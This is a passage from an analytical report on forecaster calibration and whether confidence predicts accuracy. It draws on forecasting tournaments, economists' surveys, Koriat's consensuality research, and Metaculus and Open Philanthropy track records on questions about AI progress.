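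UCLA Anderson Review reports a similar result from teams of social scientists who forecast changes in society. Teams with a record of publishing on a topic were more accurate, but teams that were more confident in their expertise or in their forecast were no more accurate than the others.

Even in a well-run tournament, one surprise can make confident, skilled forecasters score worse than untrained ones. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates over time. Then, on December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On a Brier scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, trained teams averaged 1.44 and untrained individuals averaged 1.31, equivalent to constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The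 trained teams did worse because they had been slightly more confident, though that extra confidence helped them on most questions.

### Resolution or calibration?

After the first year, the organisers put the 60 best performers into five elite teams. In the first week of a question, these superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.25, while ordinary teams with training averaged 0.40. In the last week the scores were 0.07 and 0.16. (These scores also use the 0-to-2 version.)

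The superforecasters were better calibrated than everyone else, but Mellers and colleagues attributed their accuracy "in large part" to greater resolution. On the 0-to-2 scale, being overconfident by 10 points on every answer adds only 2 × 0.1², or 0.02, to a forecaster's score. The ordinary teams were overconfident by less than 3 points on average, so fixing their calibration could have closed only a small part of the 0.15 gap in first-week scores.

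The arithmetic also implies that the superforecasters were more confident. On yes-or-no questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who is always 72% sure will score about 0.40, and one who is always 85% sure will score about 0.25. A calibrated group can't reach the lower score without making bolder forecasts. So the more confident group was more accurate here, the reverse of what Tetlock had found with hedgehogs and foxes. This is probably because the organisers had selected the superforecasters for their first-year scores, which excluded people whose bold forecasts had scored badly.

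Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, whereas forecasters who had only been lucky would have slipped back towards the average. They attribute this success partly to talent, and also to motivation and the company of other strong forecasters. In the 2014 study, superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams, so some of their resolution must have come from reading the news and changing their minds.

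Good Judgment's white paper *Superforecasters* (2021) found that members of its public site made larger errors 30 days before a question closed than superforecasters made as much as 300 days before. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is broadly consistent with the independent-agency tournament.

### Economists and the time horizon

Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters assign probabilities to ranges, such as growth of 1–2% or 2–3%. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore examined 16,559 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right two-thirds of the time.

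The economists were severely overconfident, but their confidence was still informative. Forecasts made with complete certainty were right almost three times as often as the average forecast. According to Gaskell's summary of the study, more experienced economists were right more often but also more confident, so they were no better calibrated.

The surest forecasts may have done best partly because economists made many of them late in the year. The survey asks about growth and inflation for the current calendar year and the next one. By the fourth quarter, much of the current year's data is already out, so an economist can be confident and right without special foresight.

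In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used the survey's forecasts from 1982 to 2022 to compare economists' squared errors with the variance their probabilities implied at different horizons. One to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times that variance, so a typical miss was roughly 1.4 to 2 times as big as the economists expected. At horizons under a year, the errors were smaller than they expected. The estimates for long horizons are imprecise, and for inflation they don't rule out perfect calibration. Still, a single average such as 53% against 23% could hide a large difference in calibration between forecasts for next quarter and forecasts for the year after next.

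Del Negro's second article, *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), comes closest to testing whether confidence discriminates. It estimates the percentage by which errors grow when an economist's stated uncertainty grows by 1%. A result of 1 means that errors grow in proportion to stated uncertainty, and a result of 0 means that the size of the error is unrelated to it.

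For output growth, the estimates were small and statistically indistinguishable from 0 at horizons of more than five quarters, and statistically indistinguishable from 1 at three quarters or less. The pattern for inflation was similar but weaker, with estimates of 0.2 to 0.5 at longer horizons.

Del Negro also compared economists forecasting at the same time. The more confident ones were no more accurate about output growth at long horizons, but somewhat more accurate at short ones. He then followed the same economists over time. When they became less certain about the next few quarters, their errors grew by about the same proportion as their uncertainty, but this didn't happen with forecasts of the distant future, where their errors didn't grow at all. Economists seem to recognize a turbulent period while they are in it, but they can't tell that one is coming.

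Personal habit probably explains part of the failure at long range. Some economists consistently gave forecasts of next year's growth with a standard deviation below one percentage point, while others often gave standard deviations above two. These differences were larger than any change in the group's average uncertainty over 40 years, including the jump when the pandemic struck. So a narrow range from a habitually confident economist is weak evidence that the coming year is easy to predict.

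### Why ranges do worse than yes-or-no answers

Overprecision is most obvious when people give ranges. Moore and Healy's *Trouble With Overconfidence* summarises several laboratory studies, including Soll and Klayman's from 2004, in which people gave 90% ranges for quantities such as the length of the Nile. The ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

Professionals make the same error. Moore's *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results* describes a survey in which Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked chief financial officers to forecast the return on the US stock market. The actual return fell within the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that fewer than half of the outcomes fell within experts' 75% ranges. Laypeople did worse, even those who scored in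 the top quarter on a test of numeracy. The COVID-19 study covered only four outcomes of one pandemic, so most of the misses could share one cause, that the disease spread further than most experts expected.

Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers than when they gave ranges. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because the same mistake about one's own accuracy produces a larger shortfall with ranges. Suppose a forecaster's best guesses are unbiased, and her errors follow a bell curve but are twice as large as she thinks. Her 80% ranges will contain the outcome only 48% of the time, a shortfall of 32 points. If she instead answers yes-or-no questions about the same quantities, with thresholds that she thinks the outcome has an 80% chance of exceeding, she will be right 66% of the time, a shortfall of 14 points.

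This happens because a range can miss on either side, while a "yes" is still correct when the outcome is far above the threshold. Yes-or-no questions also limit how badly a forecaster can do, since a guess between two answers is right half the time, while a guess at a narrow range may almost never be right.

Inconsistent widths further reduce coverage. If a forecaster's 80% ranges are the right width on average, but half are 50% too wide and half are 50% too narrow for no good reason, they will contain the outcome only about 71% of the time, because the wide ranges gain less coverage than the narrow ones lose. Soll and Klayman found that this variation contributes to the problem, but the main cause is that the ranges are too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as they should be. At that width, an 80% range would contain the outcome about 39% of the time if errors follow a bell curve.

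The way a question is asked also matters, since people gave wider ranges when Soll and Klayman asked them for the low end and the high end separately. This makes it risky to compare the coverage of two surveys that collected ranges in different ways, and riskier still to treat good calibration on yes-or-no questions as proof that someone's ranges are wide enough.

### What training and feedback improve

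The geopolitical tournament offers unusually good evidence on training because the organisers assigned people to it at random. An online course of about an hour taught forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Moore and colleagues report these averages:

| Group | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
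| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mainly made people less sure, while teamwork mainly made them more accurate. The benefits of training lasted the whole forecasting year, which surprised the researchers. Mellers and colleagues found that both training and teamwork improved resolution as well as calibration, so the gains went beyond a general drop in confidence. A later analysis of the tournament, summarised on the blog Entropic Thoughts, found that the training had worked by reducing noise (random scatter in people's forecasts), although its designers had meant it to reduce bias.

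The evidence that feedback improves calibration is mixed. Feedback could explain why weather forecasters are better calibrated than Tetlock's experts. But if it were the main cause of good calibration, people in the tournament should have become better calibrated as their scores came in. Moore and colleagues found that they were well calibrated from the start, and that people with three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters also get regular feedback, since the official figures appear every quarter, yet they remain overconfident about the longer term. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* notes more generally that being wrong repeatedly should make people less sure of their next forecast, but that overprecision persists anyway.

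Feedback may work only when someone turns it into a score. An economist who said growth would probably be 2–3% can call 3.4% a near miss, but a forecaster who gave the correct range a 10% probability can't easily do that once a Brier score appears next to their name. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and the tournament had no unscored comparison group.

### When confidence was informative

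In these fields, forecasters' confidence tracked accuracy better under the following conditions. Readers can check whether an AI question meets each condition before its answer is known.

- The outcome is due within about a year. The economists' stated uncertainty tracked their errors over three quarters and told readers almost nothing about output growth beyond five. Tournament questions stayed open for 114 days on average.
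- The forecaster has answered many similar questions and received scores for them. Without such a record, a reader can't tell whether this person's 90% has meant 90% or 70% in the past.
- The forecaster has given a probability or a range. Self-rated expertise was a poor substitute in the tournament. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that past long-range forecasts rarely came with any stated degree of confidence, and that many were too vague to check.
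- The forecast is recent, especially if it is close to 0% or 100%. In the tournament, early claims of certainty failed about three times in ten.
- The process behind the outcome still works as it did when the forecaster built up their record. Rain meets this condition, and a new pandemic doesn't.

The evidence for the first condition is the most direct, because Del Negro measured the same economists on the same quantities at different horizons. The last condition, a stable process, is the hardest to test. No study here varied stability while holding everything else fixed, and forecasters often learn that the process has changed only when their confident forecasts start to fail. A question about a benchmark score three months away could meet the first four conditions but fail this one if a new training method has just changed how fast scores rise.

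## Why can higher confidence mark the wrong answer?

In most of the research described so far, confident judgments were right more often than hesitant ones, even when people were far too sure of themselves. Some questions reverse this pattern. The surer of two people is more likely to be right when they disagree about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong when the choice is between Canberra and Sydney for Australia's. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, the psychologist Asher Koriat (2012) uses these examples to argue that confidence follows the answer most people would choose, whether or not it is correct.

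The idea grew out of a puzzle that Koriat (2008) recounts in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*. In 1975 he asked people to match pairs of foreign words, such as "chou" and "mei", with "beautiful" and "ugly". They had never heard of some of the languages, yet they were right 58% of the time, a little better than chance. They also seemed to know which of their guesses were good, since they were right on 54% of the guesses they were least sure of and 66% of those they were most sure of.

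Most people chose the right translation, so confidence could have been tracking either an answer's correctness or its popularity. To separate the two, Koriat added many word pairs in 1976 that most people get wrong. On those pairs, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

In the 2008 experiment, Koriat gave 41 psychology students 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each, including many he had picked to mislead. For each question, the students chose an answer and said how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. He then sorted the questions by whether a clear majority (at least 28 of the 41) had chosen the right answer, a clear majority had chosen the wrong answer, or there was no clear majority.

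| Questions | Number | Average confidence | Share right | Right answer held more confidently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear majority right | 35 | 77.8% | 80.6% | 74% |
| No clear majority | 57 | 65.0% | 52.6% | 52% |
| Clear majority wrong | 13 | 69.2% | 22.9% | 38% |

The last column shows how often students were more confident in one of their right answers than in one of their wrong ones, leaving out ties. The percentages are converted from Koriat's correlations of 0.47, 0.04 and −0.24, and 50% would mean that confidence carried no information. Over all 105 questions the figure was 62%. Someone who hadn't sorted the questions would have concluded that confidence was a modest but useful guide, and would have missed the 13 questions on which students tended to be more confident in their wrong answers.

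The better-scoring half of the students showed the same pattern as the rest. Koriat calls this pattern the *consensuality principle*, meaning that people are surer of an answer when more people choose it, whether or not it is right. Koriat (2011) found the same pattern when people compared lines and shapes, and *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat and Adiv, 2015) reviews evidence from other fields. Much of this work is Koriat's own, but Brewer and Sampaio (2006) found a similar reversal with sentences that people tend to misremember. On a seven-point scale, their participants' confidence averaged 5.8 when they were wrong about such a sentence and 5.0 when they were right.

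### Following the more confident person

In 2012, Koriat tested how this affects a choice between two people. He paired participants who had worked alone and were about equally accurate, and on each question took the more confident person's answer. He first put everyone's confidence on a common scale, so that a person who habitually says 90% had no advantage over one who habitually says 70%.

In one experiment, people judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. On the items that most people got right, the more confident member of each pair of participants was correct 85.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the pair's better member. On the items that most people got wrong, the more confident member was correct 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member and 31.9% for the less confident member.

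The harm was less certain with general-knowledge questions. Koriat reports in the paper's supplement that following the more confident student gave 19.2% correct answers on the misleading questions, while following the better student gave 23.1%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Koriat chose many misleading questions on purpose, so these experiments don't show how common such questions are. In another experiment, he paired European countries at random and asked which of the two had the larger area. People who chose correctly were surer than those who chose wrongly for 78 pairs, and less sure for nine, or about one in ten. Following the more confident of two people gave 81.4% correct answers, compared with 78.4% for the more accurate of the two. Koriat concludes that someone who can't tell which questions are misleading will generally do well to trust confidence.

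### Three considerations from a shared pool

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, attributes the pattern to how people choose between answers. A person facing a two-way question thinks of a handful of considerations, each supporting one answer. They choose the answer that most of the handful supports, and they feel surer the more the considerations agree. People with similar experience draw on largely the same pool of considerations, so an answer that most of the pool supports will be both popular and confidently held. That answer can be wrong, because people don't check the pool against the facts.

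Koriat (2024), in *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response*, argues that confidence predicts whether a person would give the same answer if asked again, and that it tracks accuracy only indirectly, through this consistency.

In a small version of the model, each person draws three considerations at random and chooses the answer that most of them favor. The person feels sure if all three agree and unsure if they split two to one. Koriat's calculations mostly use seven considerations, but people he asked to write down their reasons listed 3.17 on average.

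Suppose 70% of the pool favours the truth. The possible draws are:

- three for the truth: 0.7³ = 0.343
- three against it: 0.3³ = 0.027
- two for and one against: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441
- one for and two against: 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189

People who feel sure are right 93% of the time (0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027)), compared with 70% (0.441 / (0.441 + 0.189)) for people who feel unsure.

If only 30% of the pool favours the truth, the shares of right and wrong answers swap. People who feel sure are then right 0.027 / 0.370 = 7% of the time, compared with 0.189 / 0.630 = 30% for people who feel unsure.

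| Share of pool favouring the truth | People who feel sure | Right when sure | Right when unsure | Right overall | Right if you follow the surer of two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 93% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 30% | 37% | 7% | 30% | 22% | 16% |

The last column is calculated as if a coin flip decided whenever both people were equally sure. The gain and loss in that column are each five or six points, about the same as in Koriat's experiment with lines and shapes.

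In the second column, 37% of people feel sure in both cases, so a person can't tell which kind of question it is from their own confidence or from the number of confident people.

More thought doesn't help either if it only brings up more considerations from the same pool. When people draw seven considerations instead of three, the share who get the misleading question right falls from 22% to 13%. They would need considerations from outside the pool, such as an Australian's knowledge of Canberra.

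A forecaster's record usually mixes both kinds of question. If one question in ten is misleading, people in this model are right 84% of the time when sure and 66% when unsure, so their confidence discriminates well. If half the questions are misleading, sure and unsure answers are right equally often, and if more than half are, the unsure answers are right more often.

The model is crude because it weights every consideration equally and treats everyone as sharing one pool, which is less true of specialists than of psychology students. But it shows that people can sensibly base their confidence on how well their evidence agrees and still be most confident when they are wrong.

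### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

Three considerations are a small sample, even though they may feel conclusive when they agree. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky studied this kind of mistake in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They argued that people judge evidence mainly by its *strength*, meaning how striking it is, and pay too little attention to its *weight*, meaning how reliable it is. A glowing letter of recommendation is strong evidence, but it has little weight if the writer barely knows the candidate.

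A draft of the paper, which Tversky (1990) included in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes an experiment in which sixteen Stanford students imagined a coin that lands on one side three times in five when spun, without knowing which side. They saw the results of several series of spins and judged how likely the coin was to favour heads.

The correct answer depends only on how many more heads than tails came up, because each extra head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both have five more heads than tails, so both give odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. The students' median answers were 92.5% for the five spins and 60% for the 33 spins.

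Two further experiments varied other things that people tend to neglect. One varied the probability, before any spins, that the coin favoured heads. In the other, students had to decide whether a coin lands heads 60% of the time or has a different bias, and the experiment varied that second bias. Each pair of rows below compares a case that made students confident with one that didn't.

| What the students knew | Median confidence | Correct probability |
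|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 3 spins | 85% | 77% |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 60% | 88% |
| 9 heads in 10 spins; 10% chance beforehand that the coin favoured heads | 85% | 74% |
| 5 heads in 10 spins; 90% chance beforehand that the coin favoured heads | 60% | 90% |
| 10 heads in 12 spins; the alternative was a fair coin | 85% | 80% |
| 7 heads in 12 spins; the alternative was a coin that lands heads 25% of the time | 65% | 95% |

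In all three pairs, the students were more confident in the case where they had less reason to be. These are extreme cases, chosen for this report to show the reversal. When students compared series of the same length, their confidence rose with the correct probability, but it was a poor guide to that probability when the length, the starting odds or the alternative changed.

AI forecasters also rely on evidence of very different weight. Someone who has just watched a startling demonstration of a new model is roughly like a student who saw three heads in a row. Someone who has studied years of unremarkable test results and found a slight tilt in one direction may sound much less sure but be more likely to be right.

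### Are people more overconfident on hard questions?

People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and slightly underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the *hard–easy effect*. For example, Koriat's students were 78% sure and 81% right on the questions that most got right, and 69% sure and 23% right on those that most got wrong. Tversky (1992), in the final report of *Decision Under Conflict*, suggests that strength and weight can explain the effect. A hard question may bring one-sided arguments to mind as readily as an easy one does, but the arguments are less reliable.

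If that is right, readers should discount confident answers more heavily when the question is hard. But Juslin, Winman and Olsson replied in 2000 that much of the hard–easy effect is a statistical artefact. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster takes many ten-question tests and is 75% sure of every answer. By luck, she will get six or fewer right on about 22% of the tests, and nine or ten right on about 24%. A researcher who calls the low-scoring tests "hard" and the high-scoring tests "easy" will find her overconfident by at least 15 points on the hard ones and underconfident by at least 15 points on the easy ones. These apparent errors arise because the researcher used the same scores to define difficulty and to measure overconfidence.

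The limits of the confidence scale can produce the same pattern. Reported confidence can't go below 50% or above 100%, so random variation in the reports raises the average confidence of someone who is purely guessing and lowers that of someone who knows every answer.

The choice of questions also matters. Koriat notes that overconfidence shrinks or disappears when researchers sample questions representatively instead of looking for tricky ones. Tversky and Griffin tried to avoid this problem by having 111 students forecast 12 events due within two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would avoid losing either of their next two games. The students' confidence was still 77%, while their accuracy was only 62%. But because they all forecast the same 12 events, two or three surprising outcomes could account for much of the gap.

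Luck cannot explain the low scores on Koriat's misleading questions, because with 41 people answering, a question that 69% of people would normally get right will almost never produce a score near 23%. The artefact also concerns calibration, so it doesn't explain why students were surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. It does undermine any general rule that hard questions make people overconfident, at least when the evidence comes from sorting questions by how people did on them. Anyone who sorts AI questions by whether forecasters got them right will find overconfidence on the ones they got wrong, however good the forecasters are.

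### What could make AI questions misleading?

After Koriat's 2012 paper appeared, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig asked, in comments reported by the British Psychological Society, whether any cues show in advance that a question will mislead the crowd. If such cues exist, people could follow the most confident member of a group on ordinary questions and the least confident on misleading ones. Some methods of combining forecasts are designed to do something similar. Koriat's participants answered quiz questions and compared shapes, so the idea that AI questions can mislead forecasters in the same way is a hypothesis, though there are some reasons to take it seriously.

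One reason is that forecasters may share a *reference class*, the set of past cases with which they compare a new one. Koriat draws on a theory by Gigerenzer and colleagues, in which people answer unfamiliar questions with cues that have worked before. For example, they may guess that a country's capital is its best-known city, which is right for Norway but wrong for Australia. If most people who forecast the spread of AI think of electricity and the personal computer, they will tend to agree that it will be slow, and to be sure of it. Their agreement adds little to the evidence of those two cases, and they will all be wrong if AI spreads quickly.

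A change in trend could have the same effect. If the best score on a benchmark has risen by ten points a year for five years, almost everything a forecaster knows about it suggests another ten-point rise. If a new training method then doubles the pace, most of the evidence will still reflect the old rate for a while, and the forecasters with the most consistent evidence will be the most confident and make the largest errors. Past underestimates of AI progress would fit this explanation, but they would also fit others.

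Unlike quiz questions, AI questions share drivers, such as growth in computing power, so misleading ones might arrive all at once. Suppose the three-draw model describes a forecaster who faces nine ordinary years and then one in which every question is misleading. Over the decade, she is right 84% of the time when sure, the same as if the misleading questions had been spread evenly. But when sure, she is right 93% of the time in each of the first nine years and 7% of the time in the last, and no one could have predicted the change from her record.

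Examples of AI questions on which the confident majority was wrong would not be enough to show that higher confidence can mark the wrong answer. If a crowd's 80% forecasts are well calibrated, one in five will still favor the wrong answer, and those forecasts will look misleading afterwards even if the crowd was only unlucky.

When most forecasters are wrong about a question, the most confident ones will usually be wrong too. This results from how the forecasts are distributed and has little to do with psychology. Suppose forecasts of one event are spread evenly between 40% and 90%. Those above 50% average 70%, which is 20 points from 50%, while those below it average 45%, which is only five points away. If the event doesn't happen, the people who leaned the wrong way were therefore more confident on average. Any cluster of forecasts centred well away from 50% produces this pattern when the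 majority is wrong.

A fair test would sort the questions into two groups before anyone knows the outcomes. The first would contain questions on which forecasters mostly give the same reasons and the underlying trend may recently have changed, and the second would contain questions on which their reasons vary and the trend looks stable. The written explanations that many LEAP panelists provide could help sort them. If Koriat's account applies to AI, confidence should discriminate less well between right and wrong answers in the first group, or even be higher for wrong answers, and the majority should be wrong there more often than its own probabilities imply. The questions would have to cover several years and several unrelated drivers, because otherwise one surprise could produce the whole result.

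## Do confident crowd forecasts about AI come true more often?

Koriat's participants were sometimes confident and wrong together, but they were answering quiz questions. Measuring how often this happens to people forecasting AI requires questions about AI whose answers are now known, and much of the public evidence comes from Metaculus. The site publishes two combined forecasts for each question. The *community prediction* is a time-weighted median of members' forecasts. The *Metaculus prediction* gives more weight to members with good records and then *extremises* the result, moving it further from 50%. The detailed analyses of these forecasts date from 2021 to 2023, so they cover an earlier period of AI.

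### Is a Brier score of 0.207 near chance?

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI, on which 2,052 people had made 10,497 forecasts. The questions covered topics ranging from AI capabilities to funding, legislation and export bans. Over the time the questions were open, the community prediction's Brier score averaged 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction's averaged 0.182. Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25.

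The review was a reply to criticism. The community's score on a smaller set of AI questions on the site was 0.237, which looked close to random. Metaculus objected that this set was too small and that the full set's score of 0.207 was far from chance. Someone who entered random probabilities would average 0.33. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will average worse than 0.207 on events whose true chance is between 30% and 70%.

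Metaculus also ran a simulation that assumed the community's average probability on each question was exactly right. It drew random outcomes from those probabilities many times and scored the community on each set. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than the community's actual score of 0.207, so that score would not be unusual for a perfectly calibrated crowd. A calibrated crowd that was 75% sure of every answer would average 0.1875, and on 64 questions it would score worse than 0.207 about 24% of the time.

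A crowd that always says 50% can be perfectly calibrated, so Metaculus was wrong to argue that no one can conclude its crowd was near chance if the data can't rule out perfect calibration. The simulation tests whether the probabilities could have matched how often the events happened, while the critics were asking how much the crowd knew.

The crowd is still unlikely to have been only guessing. If it had been 75% sure of every answer and right half the time, its chance of scoring 0.207 or better on 64 independent questions would be less than one in a thousand. But if the crowd's successes had an average correlation of just 0.05, the 64 questions would be equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the chance would rise to about one in twenty.

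Always saying 50% is also a weak baseline. A forecaster who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored better than 0.207 if that share was below 29% or above 71%. Metaculus's review doesn't give the share for its 64 questions, but the share is known for two similar sets of Metaculus questions, which probably overlap with the 64.

| AI questions on Metaculus | Share that happened | Score for always stating that share | Community's score |
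|---|---|---|---|
| 41 questions on whether something would happen by a date, settled by mid-2021 | 27% | 0.196 | 0.203 |
| The site's "Artificial intelligence" category in March 2023 | 36.5% | 0.232 | 0.230 to 0.237, depending on how one averages over time |

In both sets, the community did about as well as someone who gave every question the same probability. If the base rate among the 64 questions was also between 27% and 36.5%, the community's skill score relative to it was between −0.06 and 0.11, compared with 0.17 relative to always forecasting 50%. The Metaculus prediction, with a Brier score of 0.182, would have beaten the base rate at either 27% or 36.5%.

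The comparison is a little unfair to the crowd, because nobody knew these shares in advance. It also hides the fact that the crowd could, to some extent, tell likelier developments from less likely ones. The community's probabilities on the 41 questions implied that about 17 or 18 of the events would happen, but only 11 did, so the average forecast was about 16 points too high. Subtracting 16 points from every forecast would have improved the score from 0.203 to about 0.178, which is better than the base rate's 0.196.

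Metaculus compared the community's probabilities with how often events happened at each probability level, and drew a 50% confidence interval around each frequency. About half the intervals included the stated probability, as expected if the crowd was perfectly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated crowd's 90% forecasts would also come true more often than its 60% forecasts, so its confidence would discriminate right from wrong. But if the 64 questions were spread evenly over ten levels, each level would have only about six. The standard error for six forecasts of 85% is 15 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 85% from 70%.

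### Forecasts made earlier

Forecasts usually improve as an outcome approaches. Metaculus's track-record page gave these Brier scores in 2023:

| Time before the outcome | AI questions | Community | Metaculus prediction | All questions | Community | Metaculus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
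| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |

A year ahead, the community did slightly worse on AI questions than someone who always said 50%. But only 13 questions had been open that long, so a single 80% forecast turning out right instead of wrong would have lowered the average score from 0.254 to 0.208. The three-year scores come from one question and can't be used to judge the crowd's skill.

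The rows also contain different questions, because a question that was open for two months has no score for a year ahead. The Metaculus prediction's AI scores were better a year before the outcome (0.107) than at the outcome itself (0.128). Forecasters surely didn't know more a year earlier, so the difference more likely comes from luck or an easier set of questions. Across the site, the events asked about in questions that stayed open longer happened slightly less often, which makes a low score easier to get.

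The most reliable comparison in the table is probably between AI questions and all questions shortly before the outcome, where the samples are largest. A month ahead, the community's score was 0.205 on AI questions and 0.112 on all questions. Either the crowd's forecasts about AI were noticeably less informative even when little time remained, or the AI questions were harder.

### Does making the crowd bolder help?

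The Metaculus prediction scored better than the community prediction on the 64 yes-or-no questions (0.182 against 0.207, where lower is better). It gives more weight to forecasters with good records and extremises the forecast, moving it closer to 0 or 1, but the scores don't show which of these helped. Extremising would have improved calibration, without adding any information, if the community was underconfident. If forecasters with good records knew more about AI, giving them more weight would have improved resolution.

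On 88 settled questions about quantities and dates, the order was reversed, and the community did better than the Metaculus prediction on both CRPS and the log score. The community's average CRPS was 0.096 and the Metaculus prediction's was 0.103, where lower is better and spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172. Replying to a reader, Metaculus explained that the community had been overconfident on the AI quantities it forecast worst, and that extremising had increased the overconfidence.

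This fits Soll and Klayman's finding that people are more overconfident when they give ranges than when they choose between two answers. A reader also can't correct a crowd's forecasts about AI with a single rule, because moving probabilities away from 50% may have helped on yes-or-no questions, while narrower distributions made forecasts of quantities worse.

### Errors in opposite directions

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with prize money. Its 111 questions asked about scores on AI benchmarks, computing power, the number of papers in various research fields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Their time horizons ranged from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had clear outcomes, and Open Philanthropy scored the Metaculus prediction as it stood when each question closed.

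The average log score on the AI questions was 0.701. Higher scores are better, and spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The average for all settled questions about quantities on the site was 2.17. Part of this gap may come from how question writers set the allowed ranges, because a wide range makes the even spread easier to beat. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a better forecast. The analyst who did the scoring, who was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, suggests the AI questions may have been harder, or may have attracted less careful forecasting despite the prizes.

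Open Philanthropy then tested whether the crowd's forecasts tended to be too high or too low. For each question, it found the percentile of the crowd's probability distribution at which the outcome fell. If an outcome fell at the 90th percentile, for example, the crowd had given a 90% chance to a lower value. If a crowd is well calibrated, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Across all 69 questions, Open Philanthropy found no sign that they were spread unevenly.

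The results were different when the questions were grouped by topic. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could explain that.

A hypothetical example shows how such errors can cancel out. A crowd forecasts 20 benchmark scores and 20 paper counts. The benchmark outcomes are spread evenly over the top half of the crowd's distributions, and the paper counts over the bottom half. These distributions also imply answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an outcome will exceed the value that the crowd gives it a 20% chance of exceeding.

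| Crowd's probability of exceeding a value | Benchmarks | Paper counts | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| 80% | 20 of 20 (100%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

The crowd's 80% forecasts always come true for benchmarks but only 60% of the time for paper counts. The crowd therefore looks perfectly calibrated overall, even though its probabilities are wrong for both topics. Someone who saw only the combined record would trust its forecasts on both topics equally.

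Errors can also cancel out within one kind of question. On the 41 yes-or-no questions settled by mid-2021, the community's Brier score was 0.2027, almost the same as the 0.2032 expected if its probabilities were right. But those probabilities implied 17 or 18 events, and only 11 happened. If a crowd's probabilities are all too high, its low ones are underconfident and its high ones are overconfident, which shifts the score in opposite directions. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would see 11 or fewer events only 2.5% of the time. AI questions share causes, so the true figure is higher and the evidence of bias is weaker than 2.5% suggests.

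The same caution applies to the benchmark result, because one period of fast progress could have raised many scores at once. The analyst also personally doubts that some of the other measures have much to do with AI progress. The supercomputers in one set of questions seem mostly to run numerical simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions settled before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

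When the tournament crowd's forecast was too high, the outcome fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. If the crowd were well calibrated, outcomes in the lower half would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. So when the crowd overestimated something, it was usually far too sure as well. Its scores didn't depend on how far ahead it was forecasting or how many people took part, although every question had between 25 and 100 forecasters.

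An earlier series of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, weakly suggests the opposite, that forecasters were underconfident. A mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered it, and 23 of its yes-or-no questions had settled by 2023. Open Philanthropy estimated how extreme the forecasts were compared with the true probabilities, on a scale where 1 is right and lower numbers mean underconfidence. Its estimate of 0.483 would mean that events these forecasters put at 70% really had about an 85% chance. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.145 to 1.001, which corresponds to a true chance anywhere from over 99% down to 70%.

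### A million forecasts

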